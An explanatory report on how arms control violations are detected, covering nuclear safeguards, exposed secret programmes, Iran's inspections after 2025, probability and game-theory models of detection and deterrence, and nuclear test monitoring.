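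In 1997 the IAEA agreed the text of the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. More than 140 states now apply it. As well as nuclear material, they report things such as uranium mines, certain research, and factories that make centrifuge parts. To take samples or resolve a doubt, inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site, often at two hours' notice, and places elsewhere at 24 hours' notice. Before 1991, a protocol of this kind would have let them enter neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. The protocol also allows sampling over wide areas, which the air samplers proposed by Kemp would need, but only after the IAEA's board has approved the method. The board has never approved it.

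The agency also began to assess each state as a whole. Its analysts combine declarations and inspection results with trade records, scientific papers, satellite pictures and information from other governments to work out how that state could get a bomb. They can then send inspectors where a secret plant would matter most. This requires more judgement than weighing uranium cylinders, and Russia and others have complained that it allows bias and tips from hostile intelligence agencies to influence the assessments.

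Inspectors did use the new tools to reach undeclared sites in Iran. In August 2020, after months of refusal, Iran agreed to let them visit two sites of concern, and they took samples at the first soon afterwards, according to a report from the Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation. The agency's investigation of uranium traces at several undeclared sites led to Iran's referral to the UN Security Council in 2026, as Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (2026) reports. But intelligence had again come first, since much of the information about these sites came from an archive that Israeli agents had stolen from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

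### Seven secrets and who revealed them

The best-known cases of hidden nuclear work since 1991 can be set side by side. Most of the starting dates are approximate.

| Secret work | Began | Exposed | Who or what revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment with magnets and centrifuges | 1982 | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors with post-war powers |
| Libya: centrifuge programme | early 1980s | 2003 | Intelligence on the Khan network and a seized shipment, then Libya itself |
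| South Korea: laboratory experiments | about 1979 | 2004 | South Korea itself, after it accepted the Additional Protocol |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Natanz | about 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group, though intelligence agencies may have known already |
| Syria: reactor in the eastern desert | about 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence, with a letter from Iran to the IAEA days before the announcement |
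| North Korea: centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea itself |

None of these cases was first discovered by a routine inspection. Inspectors contributed mainly afterwards, by establishing what had happened and showing that some governments had given false explanations. In South Korea, however, their difficult questions helped expose the secret work. When the country had to file its first expanded declaration in 2004, it admitted that scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers and, two decades earlier, separated less than a gram of plutonium.

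The South Korean case is also the only one in the table where the state was applying the Additional Protocol when its undeclared work became known. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the protocol helps expose cheating, because a government planning a secret plant has good reason to stay out of the protocol. Iran applied it provisionally from late 2003 and stopped in February 2006, at about the time it began work on Fordow.

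North Korea's centrifuge hall is the most worrying case for anyone relying on satellites. North Korea expelled inspectors from Yongbyon in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall there that, his hosts said, held 2,000 centrifuges. Yongbyon was the most photographed nuclear site in the country, and analysts could see the building, but they did not know what was inside until Hecker's visit. The speed of the work also suggested that North Korea had practised at another site, which Hecker did not see.

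How late a discovery came depends on whether the delay is counted from the start of construction or from the start of the underlying work. Natanz became public about two years after construction began, but Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s. Libya kept its nuclear program secret for about twenty years, until October 2003, when the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts helped expose it. Libya is the only case in the table where purchases were clearly decisive in exposing the program.

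Although these discoveries came late, Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and South Korea had no bomb when their secret work became known. Only North Korea already had weapons, made from plutonium. Verification is adequate if others find a violation in time to act, and by that test the record is better than the delays suggest. But outsiders had much of that time because the programmes were slow and badly managed and, in Iraq's case, because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait.

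### The sites nobody found

Intelligence agencies contributed to most of these discoveries, but that does not mean governments can rely on their estimates. *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, compared American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what those programmes had achieved, and found errors in both directions. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The most damaging overestimate was the belief in 2002 that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Agencies that have missed one programme may come to see others that do not exist, and a government cannot easily tell whether the next warning understates or overstates the threat.

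A more basic problem is that the table leaves out the sites nobody found, which makes discovery look likelier and quicker than it is. Suppose governments began many secret plants ten years ago, and each plant had a one-in-ten chance of exposure every year. The true average time to exposure would be ten years. By now about 35 per cent of the plants would still be hidden, and a table of the others would show an average delay of less than five years.

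Some missing cases may never come to light, because a government can shut down a secret project and destroy the records. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them without any outside confirmation that they existed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and President F. W. de Klerk announced the former arsenal only in 1993. The table leaves this case out because foreign governments had long suspected the programme and South Africa had broken no treaty promise.

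There are reasons to doubt that many plants remain undiscovered. Most states that build a bomb eventually test it or let others know they have it. Governments also fall, and their successors may release the records. American teams searched Iraq freely after 2003 and found no secret enrichment plant that inspectors had missed. Such searches are the closest thing to a random audit, but they cover only a few countries, most of them already under suspicion. They offer much less reassurance about a competent government that stays in power.

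South Africa is also the best example of checking that a state's declaration is complete. After 1991 it gave the IAEA the old operating records of its enrichment plants, and inspectors spent about two years comparing the uranium those plants should have made with the uranium the state declared. They could reconstruct past production because the government wanted them to succeed. This would be far harder in a state that had destroyed its records or refused to admit inspectors.

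### Iran after June 2025

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Even then the agency knew much more about Iran's uranium than about the rest of its programme. In February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring early notice of new plants. That month the agency also lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, so it no longer knew how many Iran had.

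On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

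The IAEA estimates in its report that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 from operating records and what Iran had told it. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* explains that, by an IAEA yardstick, the total would be enough for 10 weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced uranium enriched to this level.

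Nobody outside Iran can now say where all of its more highly enriched uranium is. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by law in July 2025. It agreed a procedure for resuming inspections in Cairo that September, but ended the agreement in November after the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran. New American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. In the quarter before the board met in November, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency has also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

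Inspectors did not discover the Isfahan enrichment plant, since Iran declared it (Libnanews, 2026). But the agency does not know its exact location, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the confidential report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where the agency also thinks much of the 60 per cent uranium was stored. Commercial satellite images showed vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrance early in 2026, but not what they were carrying.

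None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. According to Dawn, the agency and Western powers believed early in 2026 that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, and it may still be where Iran left it. In November the agency said it could not rule out diversion.

Inspectors have lost "continuity of knowledge", their term for an unbroken record of where material is, kept up by seals, cameras and repeated measurement. A count made in June 2025 cannot show where the material is in November 2026. The agency aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, and this gap has lasted seventeen months. Renewed access would allow a new count but would not show what happened to the material in between. If inspectors found 400 of the 440 kilograms, the other 40 might be under rubble, lost in a damaged pipe or in a secret store. There was a similar doubt over Iraq's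 missing growth medium.

The gaps also make one another worse. An unlocated plant would matter less if inspectors knew that Iran had no spare centrifuges, and missing centrifuges would matter less if all the enriched uranium were under seal. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has put some of the missing centrifuges and unsealed uranium in a plant inspectors have not located. Enriching 60 per cent material further would also take far fewer machines than starting from natural uranium, so the plant could be much smaller than the ones Habib and Kemp described.

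Inspectors' access now depends on a political settlement. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It had twice postponed doing so in 2025, according to a statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Western governments told the board in November that nothing technical was keeping inspectors out. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, replied that the agency cannot insist on visiting sites under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes.

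The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has proposed that inspectors return gradually. The Business Times reports that the US State Department has offered $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work. With inspectors shut out, Washington hopes to find an informant like the engineer who revealed Iraq's magnets in 1991.

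## Chances of detection, deterrence and false alarms

The list of exposed nuclear sites cannot give a detection rate. Another way to test the claim that secret work will probably escape detection is to estimate how often each kind of check would succeed, then calculate their combined chance of detecting it. The formulas are short, but most of the inputs are guesses.

### Samples, years and methods

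Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed containers and its owner has tampered with 10 of them. An inspector who opens 100 at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing any particular altered container, but to find nothing the inspector has to miss all ten. The chance of that is about 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 per cent, so the inspection finds at least one about 65 per cent of the time. In general, checking a fraction *f* of the items finds at least one of *k* altered items with a probability of roughly

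1 − (1 − f)^k

To reach 90 per cent, the inspector would have to open about 205 containers.

Sampling is more likely to catch a cheat who has to take a little from many containers than one who needs only a single container. If the owner has altered one container out of 1,000, checking 100 gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and a 90 per cent chance requires checking 900. The OPCW inspects about one industrial site in twenty each year, so if it chose sites at random with equal odds, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of even visiting a single guilty plant that year.

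The cumulative chance of detection also rises over time. A secret programme with a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year has a 67 per cent chance of being exposed within five years, and only about 1 per cent of such programmes would last twenty. Libya's nuclear programme lasted about that long, which suggests that its yearly risk was much lower, at least while its centrifuges did not work.

This calculation assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of earlier years. But if satellites cannot see into a hall this year, they probably cannot see into it next year either. Suppose half of all secret programmes have a 40 per cent chance of exposure each year, while the other half have none because nobody is using a method that could find them. The average risk in the first year is still 20 per cent, but after five years only 46 per cent of the programmes have been exposed,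 and the share can never exceed 50 per cent.

Combining methods helps less when they share a weakness. Three methods that each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation have a 66 per cent chance together if they succeed or fail independently. If the same weakness defeats all three, they are no better than one. Before 1991, foreign analysts and inspectors were looking for centrifuges and missed the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium. More analysts looking for centrifuges would not have helped.

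Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "largely independent" layers of checks on large AI projects. Three of these rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices lie. A government that chose a small, loyal and well-rehearsed staff would weaken both layers and probably also make it harder for foreign agencies to recruit agents.

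### What silence and alarms are worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Imagine 1,000 governments, 100 of which have a secret programme, so that the initial suspicion of any one of them is 10 per cent. Five years of searching, with a 20 per cent chance of success each year, expose 67 of the 100 and leave 33 hidden. Nothing has turned up in the other 900 countries because there was nothing to find. Of the 933 governments with a clean record, 33 are guilty, so the suspicion of each has fallen to about 3.5 per cent. This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the initial suspicion and *m* is the chance that a real programme would have stayed hidden, the suspicion after a fruitless search is

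bm / (bm + 1 − b)

The answer depends heavily on *m*. If the yearly chance of exposure is 5 per cent instead of 20, a real programme has a 77 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years, and five years without a detection lower the estimated probability that a programme exists only from 10 per cent to 7.9. Two governments that differ in how much they trust the search can therefore draw different conclusions from the same clean record without either reasoning badly.

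The initial suspicion may be no better founded. In November 1993, an American estimate reportedly put the chance that North Korea had already made one or two nuclear weapons at "better than even", according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019). Three officials who worked on the policy later complained that this was "precision without accuracy". Froscher, a former CIA analyst, also notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

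When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose agencies test 10,000 suspected sites, of which 1 per cent violate the limits, and the test detects 90 per cent of violating sites but also flags 5 per cent of compliant ones. It would flag 90 violating sites and 495 compliant ones, so only about 15 per cent of flagged sites would be in violation. Raising the detection rate to 99 per cent would increase that share to just 17 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would increase it to 48 per cent.

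A second, independent and equally accurate test, applied only to the flagged sites, would raise the figure to 77 per cent, although it would wrongly clear nine guilty sites. This is a reason to visit a suspicious building before acting against it. The United States did not do so at Al-Shifa.

### When cheating pays

Verification can also prevent violations by making them a bad bet. Let *G* be what a government gains from a violation that nobody detects in time, *L* what it loses if it is caught, and *d* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating brings (1 − d)G − dL. This is more than nothing, which is what the government gets by complying, only while

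d < G / (G + L)

If a violator would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance has to be 50 per cent, and if the gain is nine times the loss, 90 per cent.

The size of the loss depends on what other governments do after a finding, and the Security Council's inaction over North Korea shows that they may do little. If they impose a loss of four times the gain, but after only half of findings, the expected loss from detection is twice the gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

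Timing also matters, because a government caught after finishing a weapon may keep most of what it gained. The 67 per cent chance of exposure over five years would not worry a government that needed only two years to finish one, because its risk in that time would be 36 per cent.

A moderate chance of detection can fail to deter a government that expects a very large gain from cheating. The government may believe that a rival will invade unless it gets the bomb, or that a new weapon would give it a lasting military lead. Sanctions seem minor by comparison, and other states can hardly threaten it with anything worse than what it already expects. Even a two-in-three chance of exposure would not stop it, but detection could still give its neighbours time to respond.

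Better detection may also change how a government cheats. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, borrow three strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang: hedging (building up abilities under legal cover), hiding, and sprinting openly for a bomb. Their model subtracts the world's ability to detect from a state's ability to conceal. When the result is low, hedging is safer than hiding. But they warn that a sudden improvement in detection might lead a state that is already hiding to pause, give up or sprint. They chose starting values of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection to represent a present advantage for the detectors, and they offer the model as an aid to thought, not a prediction.

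### The inspection game

The chance of detection depends on how inspectors and violators try to anticipate each other. A sensible government complies if inspectors always visit, so the visits are wasted, but it cheats if they stop visiting to save money. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the idea to Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, who were thinking about how the superpowers could monitor arms control agreements. Such games usually have a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with particular probabilities and neither can do better by changing its own probabilities.

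Suppose again that a violator would lose four times what it could gain, and that a visit always finds a violation if there is one. The inspectors should then visit 20 per cent of the time, which leaves the government indifferent between cheating and complying. How often the government cheats depends on how the burden of a visit compares with the harm of a missed violation for the inspectors. If the harm is 20 times the burden, the government cheats 5 per cent of the time, because at that rate the burden of a visit equals the harm it can be expected to prevent.

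If a heavier penalty raises the loss to nine times the gain, the equilibrium rate of visits falls to 10 per cent, but the rate of cheating stays at 5 per cent. Real governments are unlikely to calculate so exactly, but the example shows the risk of relaxing inspections whenever penalties get tougher.

Inspectors do better if they can commit to a strategy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Maschler's result that if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain. In the example, the inspectors would announce that they will visit at random slightly more than 20 per cent of the time. If the government believes them, it no longer has an incentive to cheat, so it complies. Treaties can make this commitment believable by writing the visits into the rules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its random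 selection of industrial plants. The convention's challenge inspections carry no such commitment.

Visits may also run out. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, and the violator knows how many are left. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, and the violator would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if caught. The inspector should then use the visit in the first period only a third of the time, because once it is used, the violator can cheat safely in the second. With a visit for each period, the inspector could stop the cheating altogether, so a small increase in the budget can matter a great deal.

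Inspections can raise false alarms or miss violations, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) recommends accounting for both errors when calculating how often inspectors must visit to deter violations. If a visit finds only half of all violations, inspectors who would otherwise need to visit 20 per cent of the time must visit 40 per cent of the time. If the gain from a violation is so large that deterrence needs a 90 per cent chance of detection, but a visit finds only 80 per cent of violations, even constant visits will not deter.

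### How secrets leak

Everyone who knows about a secret programme might reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how quickly this should happen. He wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. In his model, each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of giving the secret away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and one leak is enough to expose it. The chance of exposure within *t* years is

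1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed by the time it came out. PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest leak rate, about 4 per million people per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave the highest, about 245 per million. Using the lowest rate, he calculated that a group of about 2,500 could keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent for five years, and a group of about 1,250 could do so for ten.

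The same formula can be applied to weapons programmes.

| Staff and duration | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people for 5 years, about the staff of Kemp's small centrifuge plant | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 people for 10 years | 4% | 89% |
| 60,000 people for 15 years, the Soviet biological programme from 1974 to 1989 | 96% | Almost 100% |

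The small plant's own staff are unlikely to expose it at either leak rate, which supports the pessimistic argument. For a project of 1,000 people, the model is almost no use, because its result depends entirely on which scandal the leak rate comes from.

The Soviet programme is a useful check because its outcome is known. Even at the lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 60,000 people should have had an even chance of leaking within a little over three years. The programme's outline stayed secret for about fifteen years, until Pasechnik defected. One explanation is that most of the 60,000 did not know what their work was for. If only 5,000 knew, the chance of a leak within fifteen years drops to 26 per cent.

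Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thinks Grimes's argument fails, partly because of compartments of this kind. Grimes counted the entire staff of each agency, although far fewer people could have known the secret. He did this to be generous to the conspirators, but it makes the leak rate per person look too low. He also used only secrets that had come out, which makes the rate look too high. Nobody can say which error is larger. Hagen adds that Grimes's three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, while Snowden took great personal risks to expose PRISM. Some people also keep secrets for a living, and a plot may need to stay hidden only until it has achieved its purpose.

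The mathematics also had a flaw. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that, for groups that shrink over time, Grimes's curves showed a fall in the chance that a secret had already been exposed, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. The results for groups of constant size, including those in the table, stayed the same.

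For arms control, the main weakness is that all three leaks happened in a democracy with a free press. A Soviet microbiologist who wanted to talk had no newspaper to call, could rarely travel, and had a family within reach of the KGB. A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. Large programmes may also be harder for outsiders to assess. Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War intelligence estimates with what was happening at the time, and reports in Good Authority that agencies judged large and complex nuclear programmes less accurately than small ones. This is compatible with Grimes, because it is easier to learn that a big programme exists than to work out everything it is doing.

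Governments can try to raise the leak rate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests copying an American scheme that gives people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions collected. The scheme has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international programme could deter governments from cheating by making discovery more likely. If rewards and protection raised Grimes's lowest rate tenfold, the chance of a leak from 1,000 people over ten years would rise from 4 to 33 per cent. For 50 people over five years, it would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so even a very successful scheme would be unlikely to expose the smallest projects.

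### An empty mountain in North Korea

Bollfrass calculates that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. If secret work is rare, an agency that reports none will usually be right, which may partly explain the high accuracy. Though less common, overestimates have done enough harm to deserve attention.

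In 1989 American satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines under construction near the North Korean village of Kumchang-ni, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon nuclear complex. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, suspicion grew when analysts found that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The amount of excavated soil suggested a cavern big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams might have supplied cooling water. The suspicion became public in August 1998. FAS's *Kumchangni* records a South Korean politician's claim that the site would soon produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

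All of this was consistent with a reactor, but much of it also fit an ordinary military tunnel. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, made this point in *North Korea's Underground Construction* before anyone had been inside. He observed that North Korea put all sorts of things underground, and he urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions. In the terms used above, he was warning about a low base rate and a test with many false alarms.

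North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea dropped this demand, and the United States provided a potato-growing project and large amounts of food aid that Washington insisted was purely humanitarian. Fourteen Americans went to the site in May 1999. According to the State Department's account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy as *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they took a first tour, spent two more days underground, measured and filmed all the tunnels, and found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

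The missing equipment proved little, because an unfinished reactor site would also have been empty. The State Department's spokesman admitted that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would be expected (*US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). The measurements were much better evidence, because the tunnels were the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for a plant to extract plutonium. The Americans concluded that the site was neither, though it could house such a plant after substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels still empty in May 2000.

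Gary Samore, a White House adviser who had pressed the administration to treat the site as a serious issue, later called this the biggest mistake of his career in government. The mistake did fairly little harm, since it led to months of negotiation and some embarrassment but nobody was hurt. However, clearing one site provided little evidence about the rest of the country. In an official review of North Korea policy from that time, published by the Belfer Center, the reviewers wrote that the visit had eased some concerns but that they still had serious worries about nuclear weapons work elsewhere. They were right to worry, given the centrifuges that North Korea later showed to Hecker.

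### Iraq, 2002–2003

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the next month after a four-year absence. UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before it left in March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that flew slightly farther than allowed, but no chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme and found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

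The American government discounted these results. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had said in June 2002 that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Under Bayes' rule, this is true only if the search had no chance of success. Otherwise, finding nothing must lower the suspicion, though perhaps not by much. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons and thought the inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. After the inspectors failed to find them, the official should have been 78 per cent sure. To stay at 90 per cent, the official would have had to believe that the inspectors could never find anything, yet they had found a handful of empty warheads.

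The high initial suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and still could not account for its old growth medium and anthrax. But some of the evidence for continued deceit was weaker than it looked. Obstruction points to guilt only if guilty governments obstruct more than innocent ones do, and Saddam Hussein had a motive to obstruct even if he had no weapons, because he wanted Iran to think that he might still have them. An American commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, demanding evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some had treated the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things, which meant that no inspection could have changed their minds.

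The inspections also tested the intelligence. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, later said that his teams had visited about three dozen sites named by intelligence agencies and found something at only three, and that none of what they found was a weapon of mass destruction. If each tip had even a one-in-ten chance of leading to a banned weapon, the chance of thirty failures in a row would have been only about 4 per cent. Many of the tips may have come from the same few sources, in which case the failures were not fully independent, but a bad source behind many tips would have been just as good a reason to doubt the whole estimate.

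On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years. The invasion began on 20 March. If two more searches as long and thorough as the first had also found nothing, the official's suspicion would have fallen from 90 per cent at the start to about 37 per cent.

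## How much undetected cheating an agreement can bear: the case of nuclear tests

An official who still sees a 37 per cent chance of a violation after three fruitless searches must decide whether to accept that doubt, which depends on how much harm a hidden violation could do. The pessimistic argument assumes that whatever escapes detection is enough to matter. Nuclear testing is a good case for examining this assumption, because many officials once thought small tests too easy to hide. The size of an explosion can also be measured, so one can ask how large a test could stay hidden and what a state would gain from it.

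### Detecting a violation in time

The best-known definition of adequate verification comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Ronald Reagan. In 1988 he went before the Senate to defend the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. He said the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

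In a speech of December 1987, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze said that only a right to inspect anywhere at any time could offer hope of finding every missile, and that Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without someone noticing. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had told senators the Soviets could hide a few weapons but not "an effective military force".

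Adequate verification does not always require intrusive inspections either. The SALT agreements of 1972 relied on satellites and other national technical means, with no inspectors. According to a study released in 2025 by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, some officials had argued for verifying limits on missile launchers this way as early as 1965. Even inspectors with excellent access can be too slow, as they might be at a large enrichment plant that could make enough uranium for 17 bombs in a month.

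Whether verification is adequate depends on three quantities: the smallest violation that matters, the time until it pays off, and the time others need to respond. For any violation of at least that size, monitors have to meet this condition:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

If hidden missiles would take four years to become a usable force and a rival needs two years to counter them, monitors have two years to find them. But when a violation gives an advantage in ten days and a response takes a month, even instant detection is too late to prevent that advantage. Governments can sometimes shorten the response time. In 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a partial test ban on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

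How small a violation verification must detect is partly a political choice. Woolf writes that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect lesser violations, because letting the Soviets break treaties at will was politically damaging. In practice the two standards were often hard to tell apart, and Nitze's definition of "effective" verification closely resembled the earlier standard. The Bush administration saw no need for detailed verification measures in the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons, because it thought neither side had any interest in cheating.

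Critics replied that officials were too quick to call violations insignificant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* named the Soviet SS-25 missile and missile-tracking radar as serious military violations. One such radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, shows how officials and critics could judge the same violation differently. American satellites spotted it under construction in 1983. The Soviet Union stopped work in 1987 and later admitted that the radar broke the treaty limiting missile defences. By Nitze's test, verification had worked, since the radar never operated. In the critics' view, the Soviets had spent years building it while facing few consequences.

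Allan Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book on verification, thought that such arguments were often really about military doctrine. People can tolerate small violations if they believe that small changes in a large arsenal make no difference, but not if they see value in a slight lead. He still concluded from almost forty years of experience that timely detection of significant violations was the only workable standard.

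### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that seismometers may record thousands of kilometres away. Many thousands of earthquakes do the same every year. Seismologists can rule out most of the larger ones by their depth, because nobody can set off a bomb tens of kilometres down.

For shallow events, seismologists compare different kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, producing strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. An earthquake usually occurs when two blocks of rock slip past each other. This produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, and stronger surface waves. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore points to an explosion. The comparison works well for large events, but in small ones the weaker waves disappear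 into the background noise. Mine blasts are also hard to tell from nuclear tests because they too are explosions. As a result, a network can often detect an event without showing what caused it.

A state might also muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and deforms the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises what the US National Academies of Sciences found in 2012. The strongest muffling on record, in salt, made a test look 70 times smaller than it was. In hard rock, the Academies expected a test to look 20 to 40 times smaller.

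Multiplying those factors by the smallest yield that a network can detect greatly overstates what a state could hide. Larger bombs need larger cavities, excavating them produces rubble that satellites may see, and radioactive gas can leak out. The state also cannot be sure in advance how well the muffling will work. An earlier Academies report, from 2002, concluded that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons (1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of TNT).

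### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, experts from East and West meeting in Geneva proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships to monitor a complete test ban. They hoped it would identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. American scientists soon concluded from new test data that the experts had been too optimistic, and in 1959 other scientists worked out the theory of decoupling. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union, at first about twenty times a year.

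By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev had offered three. He believed American representatives had told Soviet ones that about three would be enough, which the Americans denied. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Khrushchev also had to weigh the danger that inspectors would spy.

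The choice between three and seven inspections could have settled little. If seismologists could not identify 100 events in a year and one of them was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right place, and seven a 7 per cent chance. If five of the events were tests, the chances of visiting at least one would be 14 and 31 per cent. Either number could have deterred cheating only if seismologists and spies could first narrow the list to a few good candidates, and in that case three might have done almost as well as seven. Even at the right place, inspectors would have had to find signs of an explosion deep underground.

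The two governments and Britain gave up on a complete ban and that August signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside. Woolf notes that the treaty left out underground tests partly because the sides could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union then conducted more than a thousand underground tests, which the treaty allowed unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, as some did. Under a complete ban with three inspections a year, a few small tests might have gone undetected, but it is hard to believe that these would have advanced either arsenal as much as a thousand open ones.

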